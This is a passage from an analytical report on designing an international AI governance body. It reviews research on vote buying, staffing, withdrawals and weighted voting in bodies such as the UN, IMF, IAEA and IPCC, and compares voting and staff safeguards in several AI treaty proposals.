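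That pattern is hard to explain without some trading of votes for money. Governments campaign for a seat years ahead and cannot know whether their term will coincide with a war. Aid also fell back soon after the term ended. If donors had given more because they noticed a poor country's needs while it was on the Council, aid should have stayed higher.

Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021) looked at how the countries voted, which Kuziemko and Werker did not. In *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, they used a record of 36,550 votes on 2,530 Council decisions between 1946 and 2015 to separate temporary members that sided with the United States on every vote in a year from those that dissented at least once. The table shows both studies' estimates of how much more money countries received while on the Council.

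| Study | Money | Circumstances | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuziemko and Werker | US aid | All years | +59% |
| Kuziemko and Werker | US aid | Busiest third of years | Nearly +170% |
| Kuziemko and Werker | UN aid | All years | +8%, possibly chance |
| Kuziemko and Werker | UN aid | Busiest third of years | +53% |
| Dreher and colleagues | US aid | Always voted with the US | +42% |
| Dreher and colleagues | IMF loans | Always voted with the US | +51% |
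| Dreher and colleagues | World Bank loans | Always voted with the US | +51% |
| Dreher and colleagues | Any of these three | Dissented at least once | No significant change |

The gap between loyal and dissenting members is statistically clear for American aid and IMF loans, but not for World Bank loans. A larger problem is that governments choose how to vote, so one that is growing closer to Washington may vote with it and receive more aid because of that closeness, without any bargain. The results held when Dreher and colleagues accounted for how often each country agreed with the United States in the General Assembly, but they concede they cannot rule out other hidden causes.

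The loans matter more for neutrality than the aid does, because the United States may spend its own money as it likes, but the IMF and the World Bank belong to all their members. Both approve loans by simple majority, so the United States cannot veto one. Its influence over lending is partly informal, since managers shape proposals in advance to avoid American opposition and both headquarters are in Washington. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2008), in *Global Horse Trading*, had already found in data on 197 countries that temporary members of the UN Security Council were more likely to be in IMF programmes. They also found some evidence that these members' programmes came with fewer conditions.

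The United States seems to reward friendly governments directly and less friendly ones through the IMF and World Bank. American aid to Tanzania rose from $38 million to $116 million when it joined the UN Security Council in 1975. Ecuador, whose president was critical of Washington, served in 1991 and 1992 and mostly supported the American position on Iraq. Its American aid fell, but its World Bank loans had risen from $45 million in 1989 to $213 million in 1990. Dreher and colleagues attribute the difference to domestic politics, since American voters may object to helping an unfriendly government and will find it harder to trace an international loan to the White House.

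Research on China is thinner. Dreher, Fuchs and colleagues (2016) found in *Apples and Dragon Fruits* that the Chinese state's grants and cheap loans to African countries mainly followed foreign policy, including how their governments voted at the UN, while its commercial lending mainly followed economic interests. China does not publish its aid country by country, so the data are less complete than the American figures. *Chinese official lending, infrastructure development and bilateral political alignment* suggests that Chinese loans may have strained relations with some heavily indebted African countries.

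If an AI body had a rotating board, a seat would probably be most valuable in a year when the board had to rule on a frontier model. Governments could offer aid, advanced chips or cheap access to models in exchange for votes, and researchers would find the chips and model access harder to count than the aid.

### Who gets the senior posts

Counting officials' nationalities is easier than establishing whether officials favour their own countries. In *Who Runs the International System?*, Novosad and Werker traced the nationalities of the UN Secretariat's most senior officials over 60 years. Small, rich democracies such as the Nordic countries were the most over-represented. Countries held more posts if they were democratic, invested heavily in diplomacy or had more economic and military power, even after Novosad and Werker allowed for the UN's duty to hire competent people.

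American influence declined over the period, but the Secretariat remained more pro-American than the world as a whole. That conclusion is based on officials' nationality, so it assumes that a Danish official leans the way Denmark does. Khrushchev claimed something close to this in 1960, and Hammarskjöld denied it, so the study cannot settle their argument.

*Leadership Selection in United Nations Peacekeeping*, which covers more than 200 leaders of 24 missions between 1990 and 2017, describes a Secretariat that tries to satisfy powerful states, reward countries that contribute to the UN's work and find people with the right skills. Staffs have become more representative of the world's population, but the top jobs have changed less. The Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024) cites a finding that the heads of peacekeeping, political affairs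 and counter-terrorism had all been white since 2007. The first two are among the posts that customarily go to permanent members of the Security Council, and Russia has long held the third.

UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, provides some evidence of how officials act in office. When Kuziemko and Werker broke down UN aid by agency, every UNICEF executive director since 1947 had been American. They found that temporary members of the Security Council received 63 percent more from UNICEF in the Council's busiest years, but no significant increase from the four other large sources of UN aid. This fits the suspicion that an agency with an American head will serve American foreign policy.

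The extra money may have come from tied American gifts, in which case no official needed to be disloyal. The UN Development Programme also had an American head for almost the whole period, yet its increase was smaller and could be due to chance. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the two agencies really differed. A study of Chinese-led agencies would also have to separate the director's choices from the donor's.

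### How often states leave, and what happens next

States rarely leave international organizations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, counted 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organizations, and the rate has not risen. States did not carry out about 90 percent of their threats to leave, and about half of those that left later returned. Even the American withdrawal list of January 2026, which names 66 bodies, includes only a handful of the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organizations to which the United States belongs.

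States are more likely to leave an international organization when their policies have moved away from those of other members or when their relative power is declining. A declining state has reason to bargain while it still has some leverage, whereas a rising state can wait. Populist and nationalist governments have not been consistently more likely to leave, although they often threaten to. Threatening to leave can be enough to win concessions, as when Trump threatened in 2018 to leave the Universal Postal Union, obtained lower costs for the United States and stayed.

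Researchers disagree about whether states are more likely to leave organizations with real authority. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no such pattern, and neither did Dijkstra and Ghassim, but Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild found that more powerful organizations lose more members. If that finding is right, an AI body with the power to license or inspect frontier labs may be more likely to lose members.

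In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) followed 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014. A quarter of them died, meaning they dissolved, stopped meeting or fell below three members. An organization that had lost a member the year before was not significantly more likely to die, but the risk was about five times as high if the departing state was a founder. The founder result is fragile, because it loses statistical significance when withdrawals are dated from when they took effect instead of when the state announced them. A founder may also leave because an organization is already failing.

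Losing an economically powerful member was associated with a lower risk of an organization's death. Some organizations reformed, some members grew closer, and about half of the powerful members that left came back. The United States left 12 organizations between 1919 and 2011, none of which died, and rejoined six. But the estimated reduction in risk is implausibly large, probably because no organization in the data died in the year immediately after a powerful member announced its withdrawal. Five of the 51 organizations that lost a powerful member eventually died.

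One of those five was the International Bauxite Association, whose founders had accepted unanimity to persuade Australia to join. Australia, which produced about 30 percent of the world's bauxite, announced its exit in 1991 even though it had a veto, and the association collapsed within a few years. An AI body without the United States would lack the country with most of the computing power, so it might resemble the bauxite association more than UNESCO, which survived two American exits.

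Powerful states can also take others with them. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries followed by 2017.

Leaving an international organization can also harm the state that leaves. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) argues that financial analysts and other governments trust a state less after it backs out of a commitment. Bakaki and Böhmelt found that states leaving economic organizations were less likely to make bilateral trade agreements in the following year. The exit may not be the cause, however, because a government that is turning away from its partners might have signed fewer agreements anyway. The United States could also find partners more easily than most states that leave, because other countries want access to its market.

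### What makes the public trust an international decision

Governments seek votes at the UN partly to persuade their own citizens. Mikulaschek, cited by Dreher and colleagues, estimates that a unanimous Security Council resolution raises American public support for using force by six to ten percentage points. Voters seem to treat agreement among many countries as a sign that a policy is sound. If aid or loans bought some of those votes, the agreement is weaker evidence than voters assume. A unanimous vote by an AI body to clear a model could falsely reassure the public in the same way if it depended on side payments.

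Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report the most relevant recent experiment on AI in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.

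Respondents preferred international rules, but only by about three percentage points, compared with 12 points for safety over innovation. The preference for international rules was strongest for military AI. People in five of the seven countries favoured international rules, Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. The idea therefore has least public support in the two countries whose participation an AI body would need most. (Some people in China may also have been reluctant to tell a survey company that they wanted less national control.)

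About 39 percent of respondents failed an attention check, but the results were much the same without them. A more serious limitation is that the proposals did not specify the international body's members or voting rules. An American who was neutral about "international" rules might reject a body in which China had an equal vote, or welcome one that could inspect Chinese labs. The experiment measures support for the general idea, so it cannot show whether weighted votes, a different membership or a good record would win over people who distrust such a body.

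### How far the data support the three objections

The fear that a powerful state will use an organization for its own purposes has the best statistical support, but the evidence does not establish capture. The timing of American aid to Council members looks more like a series of bargains than lasting control, and some members dissented anyway.

Evidence for the objection to staff is mixed. Some countries clearly hold more senior posts than others, but there is much less evidence on whether their nationals abuse those posts. The UNICEF result suggests abuse but also has an innocent explanation.

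None of these studies directly tests whether majorities treat outvoted states unfairly. The withdrawal data come closest, because they show that states with unusual preferences are more likely to leave, but a state can be in the minority without facing bias. The Council studies suggest that a rich state has ways to avoid being outvoted. Most members of an AI body would not have the money or technology to do the same, so equal votes would protect them less than the formal rule implies.

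These studies mostly find influence by the United States and its allies. Researchers have also found that Japan and Germany favour elected Council members. The studies find more Western influence partly because it is large and partly because it is easier to study. The United States has had the largest aid budget since the Second World War, has published comparable figures for decades and is the largest shareholder in the IMF and the World Bank. A Chinese official can fairly cite this research as a reason to distrust organizations in which the United States has a privileged position, although an American official could reasonably reply that Chinese influence might look just as strong if China's records were as open.

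## Voting rules and seats proposed for an international AI body

Rich states often influence an organization without any formal advantage, but a government that let an AI body license or inspect its labs would probably want written protection. Several older organizations included such protection in their rules for states that led in wealth or technology. People who design AI bodies have borrowed from these rules and sometimes copied their faults.

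### Protection for leading states in older organizations

At the IMF, members share about 5.5 percent of the votes equally and receive the rest in proportion to their quotas. The IMF calculated in 2012 that this gave the United States 421,961 votes, or 16.75 percent, and the Pacific state of Tuvalu 755. The American share is now about 16.5 percent, which is far too little to approve or stop a loan alone but enough to block changes to quotas, which need 85 percent of the votes. In 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to give more weight to countries such as China and Brazil. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2014) explained that key parts of that package needed the consent of 113 members holding 85 percent of the votes, which made American approval essential.

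China has a similar veto in the bank it leads, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. It holds about 26 percent of the votes, and the most important decisions need 75 percent. Britain and the Netherlands joined anyway, with roughly 3 percent and 1 percent of the votes. Forethought takes this as a sign that states still accept weighted voting, but allows that they may do so only where members contribute large sums.

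The IAEA protects technical leaders by reserving 13 of its 35 board seats for them. Each year the outgoing board decides which members are the most advanced in nuclear technology, worldwide or in their region. If all 13 voted together, they could block the budget or the choice of a director-general, both of which need a two-thirds majority, but none of them can block anything alone. The yearly choice lets the board follow changes in technology, but politics can affect who counts as advanced. In 1977 the board gave South Africa's seat to Egypt because of apartheid, although South Africa had the more advanced nuclear industry.

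Intelsat, which ran the first global satellite network, tied votes to use. Under its interim rules of 1964, votes were allocated by long-distance telephone traffic, and newcomers could take no more than 17 percent in total, so the American share could never fall below 50.5 percent. To keep the United States from deciding everything, 14 kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5 percent, which meant some European support. The permanent rules of 1973 allocated votes by each member's use of the satellites and capped the American share at 40 percent. According to Forethought, the United States could have built the network alone but wanted the good publicity of an international one.

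The International Seabed Authority licenses mining under the high seas. Its original rules would have allowed developing countries to outvote the United States, which was one reason the United States stayed out. In 1994 negotiators tried to meet American objections by dividing the Authority's 36-member council into voting chambers. Four large consumers of the minerals form one chamber, four large investors in seabed mining another, and four exporters a third. Developing countries among the other 24 members form the fourth. An important decision needs two-thirds of the council, and it fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it, so three large investors can stop a measure that the other 33 members support.

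The 1994 agreement reserved a seat for the world's largest economy. President Bill Clinton's administration signed it, but the Senate has never approved membership. Forethought attributes the American absence to the lack of weighted votes, which is only part of the explanation. Opponents in the Senate also object to the royalties and to the Authority's power over American companies, and good voting terms did not win over those who rejected outside authority altogether.

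The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its parties tighten existing controls by a vote that also binds those who voted against. At first, a change needed the support of two-thirds of the parties, together accounting for at least half of total consumption of the chemicals, which favoured industrial countries. In 1990 the parties agreed to replace the consumption test with a double majority, which requires the two-thirds to include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. China and India joined within two years, though the promise of money to replace the chemicals probably mattered at least as much to them as the new voting rule.

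An AI body could use a double majority, with votes counted separately among states with frontier labs and states without them. Small differences in the rule's wording would have large effects because the group with labs would have only two important members, the United States and China. If a majority of each group had to vote in favour, as in the Montreal Protocol, each country would have a veto, because a majority of two is two. If a decision failed only when a majority of a group opposed it, as at the Seabed Authority, they could block it only by objecting together.

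### What the same votes are worth under different rules

Suppose five states, A to E, have 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent of the computing power used for AI. Under one state, one vote, C, D and E can outvote A and B although they have only 30 percent of the computing power. If votes are proportional to computing power and a proposal needs 51 of the 100 votes, C, D and E cannot pass a proposal by themselves.

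A member's share of the votes can differ greatly from its power to change a result. The Banzhaf index measures that power by counting the winning coalitions that would lose if the member left. A and C together have 55 votes, and a proposal they support fails if either leaves, so both are decisive. If B joins them, only A is decisive, because A can win with either B or C. The table gives each member's count under four rules.

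| Rule | A (40) | B (30) | C (15) | D (10) | E (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote: any three members | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Weighted votes, 51 needed | 11 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Weighted votes, 85 needed | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Double majority: three members with at least 51 votes | 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

With a threshold of 51, B's 30 votes have the same effect as C's 15, whatever A, D and E do, so B has no more power than C. With a threshold of 85, A and B each have a veto, so A's ten extra votes give it no more power than B. A high threshold also makes decisions rare. Of the 31 possible coalitions, 15 reach 51 votes and only five reach 85.

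The double majority helps small members without exposing large ones. A's share of all the decisive positions falls from 44 percent under the 51-vote rule to 33 percent, while E's rises from 4 percent to 11 percent. C, D and E still cannot pass anything against A and B. (The index treats every coalition as equally likely, which is unrealistic when some members are allies and others are rivals.)

The real figures are more lopsided than those in the example. By the UN AI Panel's figures, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power behind leading AI systems, China probably has about 15 percent, and all other countries together have about 10 percent. With votes in proportion, the United States would win every simple-majority vote alone. Even the IMF's threshold would not clearly protect China, because the United States and the smaller countries together would have about 85 percent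 of the votes. China would be very unlikely to join on those terms, so any body that weighted votes by computing power would need a cap like Intelsat's.

### Five proposals for AI

Many proposals for AI treaties include little about voting. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews these proposals under headings such as risk thresholds, auditing and verification, but has no heading for voting or seats. Five proposals illustrate the range of voting and seat arrangements.

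*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) drafts a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligent AI. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that considers such AI a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" instead proposes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.

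The bodies in the other three proposals would set rules for AI developers. *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, by the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), proposes a forum for standards that national regulators would apply themselves. Christoph's *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (2024) proposes a UN-based regulator with power to enforce a ban on unauthorised work on general AI. Belfield's agency, modelled on the IAEA, would write safety standards, monitor compliance and share the benefits of AI.

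| Proposal | Members | Votes | Amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Any state, but at first only the United States and China sit on the Executive Council | Consensus of the Council; each Council member can veto the technical staff's decisions | Consensus of the Council; other members may only recommend changes |
| Forethought | Nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea; others may buy in | By equity: 52 percent for the United States and 15 percent for the other founders together; a simple majority for most decisions | Two-thirds of the votes |
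| SCSP | The G20, other states that host a large AI company, and the companies | States have twice the companies' total; each state's share depends on how many such companies it hosts, with a minimum of one vote | No rule proposed |
| Christoph | Member states, companies and civil society groups | 100, 50 or 25 basic votes per state, by level of AI development, plus extra votes for the upper two levels; two-thirds for critical decisions | Provided for, with periodic reviews |
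| Belfield | Probably the United States and its allies, without China | No rule proposed | No rule proposed |

### How well they answer the fears of capture and of being outvoted

The draft by Scher and colleagues gives votes only to the United States and China, so a hostile majority of other states could not outvote them. Neither could take control of the organization without the other's consent, and the two governments would have to agree on the director-general. The draft also reduces the need to trust the staff, since American and Chinese intelligence services would check compliance separately and receive everything the technical staff collected.

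But either government could also veto an inspection on its own territory, because inspecting a suspicious site requires the Council's consensus. Scher and colleagues say they took this kind of inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they reversed its voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

In Forethought's proposed project, the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, so it could never lose an ordinary vote. No other member could change the result of one, so Britain and Japan would each have a Banzhaf count, the number of winning coalitions in which a member's vote is decisive, of zero. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would require two-thirds of the votes. The nine founders would together hold 67 percent, just enough to make these decisions without the other members.

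That protection could fail, however. Companies may buy shares but may not vote. If they bought all of the 23 percent of equity on sale to newcomers, governments would hold the other 77 percent, and the United States' 52 percent would be slightly more than two-thirds of that. If the body counted only shares whose holders can vote, the United States could then make major decisions alone. Forethought's summary of the plan includes a second safeguard, the consent of two-thirds of the founders, but its draft treaty text omits this, so anyone who used the draft would need to restore it.

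Forethought also proposes physical checks on American control. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder would be able to shut all of them down. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of an encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to cooperate to unlock it. These checks could matter more than the votes, because a government that seized the data centres on its territory could ignore a vote but could not easily run a model it could not decrypt. Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept shared shutdown controls.

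Suppose ten companies qualify under SCSP's formula, six American and four Chinese, and 20 other members have the minimum one vote each. The states then have 30 votes and the companies 15. The American government would have 13 percent of all votes, or a third if all six American companies voted with it. China would have 9 percent, or 22 percent with its companies. The 20 other members would have 44 percent, so the largest AI powers would still need partners. The formula therefore addresses the fear of capture fairly well. But counting companies is a crude measure of a country's importance, because a government could gain votes by splitting a leading AI company in two, or lose them if two of its labs merged.

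The protection Christoph offers depends on how many extra votes a country would earn for technological contributions, which he does not specify. If every UN member joined, with the United States and China alone at the top level and 30 states in the middle, the two leading countries would together have about 3 percent of the basic votes. They could block a critical decision only if the extra votes raised their share to many times that level.

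Christoph would also cap the voting power of any member or coalition at 40 percent. Read literally, this would make critical decisions impossible, because the states that supply the necessary two-thirds are themselves a coalition. He probably means permanent blocs, but states can vote together without declaring a bloc, so the cap would be hard to enforce except against a single large member.

The agency Belfield proposes would avoid a hostile majority mainly by choosing its members. Belfield would like every country with frontier AI in the same forum, but expects three obstacles: general hostility between the United States and China, China's objection to American limits on chip exports, and fear of Chinese espionage. An agency of American allies would be easy to found but would give China no reason to believe its findings. Belfield also suggests that members might refuse to sell advanced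 chips to countries that did not meet the agency's standards. The agency's most important vote would then be on whether a country had complied, and Belfield does not discuss who would cast it.

### The objection that weighting is illegitimate

Weighted voting can protect leading states if others try to capture the organization, but it can also help leading states capture it themselves. Developing countries have complained for decades that they have too few votes in the IMF and that its loan conditions are therefore too strict. According to research that Forethought summarises, weighted voting may also reduce compliance, because states have less reason to obey rules they could not influence.

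Scher and colleagues' draft is especially open to this objection. India, for instance, would have to place almost all of its AI chips in monitored buildings. The United States and China could then amend the treaty without India's consent, and other members could impose sanctions or, as a last resort, attack data centres that broke the rules. Scher and colleagues argue that fewer decision-makers can respond faster, that these two countries already dominate AI, and that other powerful states may later join the Council. India might accept those arguments in an emergency, but in ordinary negotiations it would probably demand a seat on the Council before agreeing.

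Forethought admits that its group of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as perhaps the only version the United States would accept. On LessWrong, an online forum where the proposal appeared, one reader called it a permanent world dictatorship by five English-speaking countries. The 67 percent share belongs to nine founders, not five, but the reader was right that China would want more say and that countries without a vote had little reason to be content.

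Leading states can reply that a body they refuse to join would have almost no labs to regulate, and that equal votes would give a government with no AI industry the power to close another country's. They can also argue that weighted voting is not capture if every member agreed to the weights and the body keeps to its purpose. Developing countries campaigned against weighted voting in general in the 1960s and 1970s, but some supported it in development banks and commodity agreements, where they received loans or steadier prices in return. They refused it at the Seabed Authority, which offered a share of uncertain future royalties.

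A country without frontier labs might accept a smaller vote in return for something valuable and reliable, such as access to advanced models. Forethought proposes a project that would give such countries access to its models and a tenth of its equity if they do not train frontier models without permission. An American majority would decide most questions about how the project is run. The promise would be more credible if these countries could block changes to it.

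A double majority would give them that power, and the states with labs would lose only the ability to act without wider support. They would still be protected against being outvoted, though they do not need the same protection from every kind of decision. Western governments accepted equal votes in GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, because it was mostly a place to negotiate and was easy to leave. An AI body could likewise use equal votes to commission scientific reports and a double majority to adopt binding standards.

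### Deadlock between two veto holders

If the United States and China each had a veto, the outcome of a disagreement would depend on what happened when the body made no decision. In Scher and colleagues' draft, this varies with the subject:

- **Medium-sized training runs** need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, so a disagreement stops the run.
- **Inspections of suspicious sites** need the consent of both governments, so a disagreement leaves the site unvisited.
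- **Emergency limits** that the director-general imposes lapse after 30 days unless both governments approve them, so a disagreement restores the looser limit.

Better algorithms let developers build a more capable model with the same amount of computation, so a fixed limit becomes less strict every year. A government could therefore weaken the treaty by refusing to tighten the limit. Scher and colleagues could prevent this by keeping emergency limits in force until both governments voted to lift them. But this would let one official, with the support of either government, restrict the whole industry indefinitely, and both governments would fight much harder over who was appointed.

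Older organizations found other ways around a veto. At Intelsat, the United States normally needed 12.5 percent of the vote from other members. If members had not agreed on a budget, a contract or a launch within 60 days, this fell to 8.5 percent, which the United States could get without any European votes. The rule ended delays in favour of the strongest member, so China would reject an AI version that favoured the United States. In the Council of the EU, where governments vote on European laws, blocking a proposal on population grounds takes at least four countries, so the three largest cannot do it alone.

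If an AI body copied the EU rule, the United States and China would each need three partners to block a decision, and a measure that only one country opposed would pass. Both could usually find three, the United States among its allies and China among the members of WAICO. WAICO itself gives no member a veto and decides by two-thirds when consensus fails. The US Senate might still reject such a rule, as it has refused the Seabed Authority, where a large consumer or investor needs only two partners in its chamber to block a measure.

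### Weights that go stale

Voting shares are easiest to agree on when an organization is new, and the members that gain from them then have reason to resist change. The US Congress took more than five years to approve the quota reform that IMF governors agreed on in 2010, according to Devex's *3 things to know about IMF quota reform*. China still has only about 6 percent of the IMF's votes, although it produces about a sixth of the world's output.

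The next reform has been slow too. In December 2023 the governors approved a 50 percent increase in all quotas, which takes effect only when members with at least 85 percent of total quotas have consented (IMF, 2025). In April 2026 the IMF's managing director still hoped Congress would approve it, Lawder and Shalal reported. By August the IMF had extended the deadline to 15 November, according to Yaregal (2026), in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*. Even if the reform takes effect, it will leave the distribution of votes unchanged and keep the American veto, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*.

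In the five-member example, suppose that C's labs overtake B's, so that C should have 30 votes and B 15. Swapping their votes would make no difference with a threshold of 51, because B and C already have equal power. With a threshold of 85, C would gain a veto and B would lose one, so B would resist the change. If changing the weights also took 85 votes, B could block the correction indefinitely.

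AI changes much faster than national economies. SCSP's proposal, drafted in about 2023, named the United Arab Emirates as a state that might qualify for membership, citing a language model the country had released that May. By the end of 2026, nearly all frontier labs were in the United States or China. Voting weights set in 2023 would already be misleading, and weights set in 2026 could be just as wrong by 2029 if Europe, India or the Gulf states catch up.

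Intelsat avoided much of this trouble by recalculating votes from each member's use of the satellites. The American share fell from 61 percent to about a quarter by the mid-1980s without a new treaty for each change. The IAEA's yearly choice of advanced members has a similar purpose. Either method would suit an AI body better than fixed percentages, provided that the founders wrote it into the treaty before anyone knew which countries it would disadvantage.

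Rewarding use made sense for Intelsat, which wanted its members to use more satellites. But a safety body that automatically gave votes for computing power would reward governments for building larger data centres, which could speed up the race it was supposed to restrain. It could reduce this problem by capping each member's share and counting only chips that the member had declared and opened to inspection. A government that hid a data centre would then lose votes. Members would still have to decide whether an American company's data centre in Abu Dhabi counted for the United States or for the Emirates.

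## Safeguards for staff, evidence, funding and exit

Even under a fair voting rule, an official could leak a lab's secrets, or a donor could decide what the staff study. Other safeguards address those risks, and governments may find them easier to accept because they do not require ranking states by importance.

### Rules for staff

Staff rules respond to the fear that officials will serve their home states. A quota guaranteeing each country a number of posts would make this fear worse, because governments would come to regard the posts as theirs. It would be safer for an AI body to set a ceiling, such as 15 percent of technical posts for any nationality, and fill all of those posts by competition. The UN AI Panel already limits each nationality to two members. A ceiling should also take into account where people have worked, because an engineer with a Canadian passport may have spent 20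 years at a Californian lab.

Governments can also nominate candidates without choosing among them. The IPCC, the climate science panel, selected 721 authors from 2,858 nominees for its sixth assessment, according to Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*. This makes it hard for a government to place a particular person, but it may not remove national loyalty. Crippa and Bayer examined 3,646 government comments on a draft IPCC summary about cutting emissions. IPCC authors changed the text in response to about a third of them. They were about 20 percentage points more likely to do so if a third of the academics responsible for the passage worked in the commenting country than if none did.

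Crippa and Bayer attribute IPCC authors' apparent favouritism towards their home governments more to career incentives than to government pressure. Two-thirds of the authors they surveyed said that IPCC reports influence national research funding, and they found no clear favouritism among authors from outside research, such as ministry officials. If career incentives are the main cause, limits on secondment would leave much of the problem in place. But the estimate for authors from outside research was only slightly smaller than the one for academics and much less precise, so favouritism among them can't be ruled out. A government may also write its best comments on subjects in which its own researchers are strong, which would produce the same pattern without any bias. When Crippa and Bayer asked 167 authors to judge invented comments, they found no favouritism towards home governments, although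 the sample was too small to be conclusive.

A simple precaution would be to bar officials from ruling on objections from their own government or a former employer. In an AI body, the former employer would often be a frontier lab. Inspectors might also own shares in a lab or hope to return to one.

Three further rules deal with such ties:

- **Limits on secondment.** Hammarskjöld's ceiling of about a third of the staff would be a reasonable start, with no seconded officials on inspection teams. The risk is a shortage of skills, which UNMOVIC faced in Iraq after it stopped relying on borrowed experts.
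- **Cooling-off periods.** In 2016 José Manuel Barroso joined the bank Goldman Sachs about two months after an 18-month restriction on former presidents of the European Commission had ended. The Commission later extended the period to three years. A ban that long could discourage AI engineers from applying, unless the body paid them for part of it.
- **Financial disclosure.** Senior UN officials must declare their assets every year, but the declarations are confidential unless they choose to publish a summary. An AI body could also make inspectors sell their shares in labs. Neither rule would reveal an unwritten promise of a job.

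Mixed-nationality teams make it harder for one disloyal inspector to slant a finding, since colleagues from other countries see the same evidence. They offer less protection against leaks, because each extra member could pass on a secret. Mixing nationalities also offers little protection if all the inspectors come from allied countries.

A non-renewable term would free the head of the body from pressure to please the governments that decide on reappointment. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve one term of eight years. But a fixed term doesn't protect a head whom members can dismiss early. In April 2002 the members of the OPCW, the chemical weapons body, removed its director-general, José Bustani, by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The United States had accused Bustani of mismanagement. Bustani said it really objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the chemical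 weapons treaty. An international tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful in 2003, but by then he had been out of office for more than a year.

In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the director-general serves four years, renewable once, and the Executive Council can recall them. The United States and China would both have to agree to a recall, but either could refuse a second term, so the director-general would have reason to avoid offending either country. A single term of six or seven years would remove that pressure, but it would also keep a poor leader in office for longer.

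### Who controls the wording of a scientific report

Scientific reports are also open to capture, because a government that controls the wording can hide inconvenient evidence. At the IPCC, experts review the first draft, experts and governments review the second, and governments review the third, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers environmental talks. Delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. They accept the much longer underlying report without discussing each line (IPCC, 2024).

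A government that has approved every sentence of a summary will find it harder to dismiss the science later, but it can also bargain over the wording. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, the basis for calculating how much more the world can emit before it passes a given temperature. *Changing climate change* says this was reportedly the last part of the summary to be approved. The finding survived, partly because its authors had expected resistance and prepared for it. A decade later, major emitters and fossil fuel producers including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia weakened another summary, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

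The consensus rule also lets a few governments hold up the work. In October 2026 IPCC members failed for the sixth time to agree on when to publish their next reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). The dispute has lasted nearly three years (Varadhan, 2026, *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review*). Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya resisted finishing in time for the UN's 2028 review of climate action, arguing that rigour and wide participation require more time. On 4 December members agreed on a budget for 2027 but postponed the timetable again (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). An AI assessment delayed by three years would describe models no longer in use.

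Governments requested the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley summit, but its writers control it. In the second edition, published in February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that the writing team had full discretion over the content and that government-nominated advisers gave only technical feedback. Under the first edition's rules, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair could settle disputes, and advisers who still disagreed could have their views noted in a footnote or appendix.

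The UN, the EU, the OECD and 29 countries nominated advisers for the 2026 edition:

- **Europe:** Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and Ukraine
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea
- **The Americas:** Brazil, Canada, Chile and Mexico
- **The Middle East:** Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates
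- **Africa:** Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda

Nominating an adviser is a weak form of backing, since the report does not claim to represent any government's views. The United States and Russia are not on the list. According to the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, the United States supported the first edition and commented on drafts of the second but declined to back the final version. This did not delay publication, whereas an American objection at the IPCC could have blocked the summary.

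This method makes the chair very powerful. Britain commissioned Bengio to lead the work, and staff from the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Quebec institute Bengio is affiliated with, run the secretariat. Bengio also co-chairs the UN AI Panel, so the two international assessments are not fully independent of each other. The 2026 edition lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its industry reviewers, but no company from China. A Chinese lab might complain about this, and the fact that two of the edition's senior advisers are from Tsinghua University in Beijing only partly addresses that complaint.

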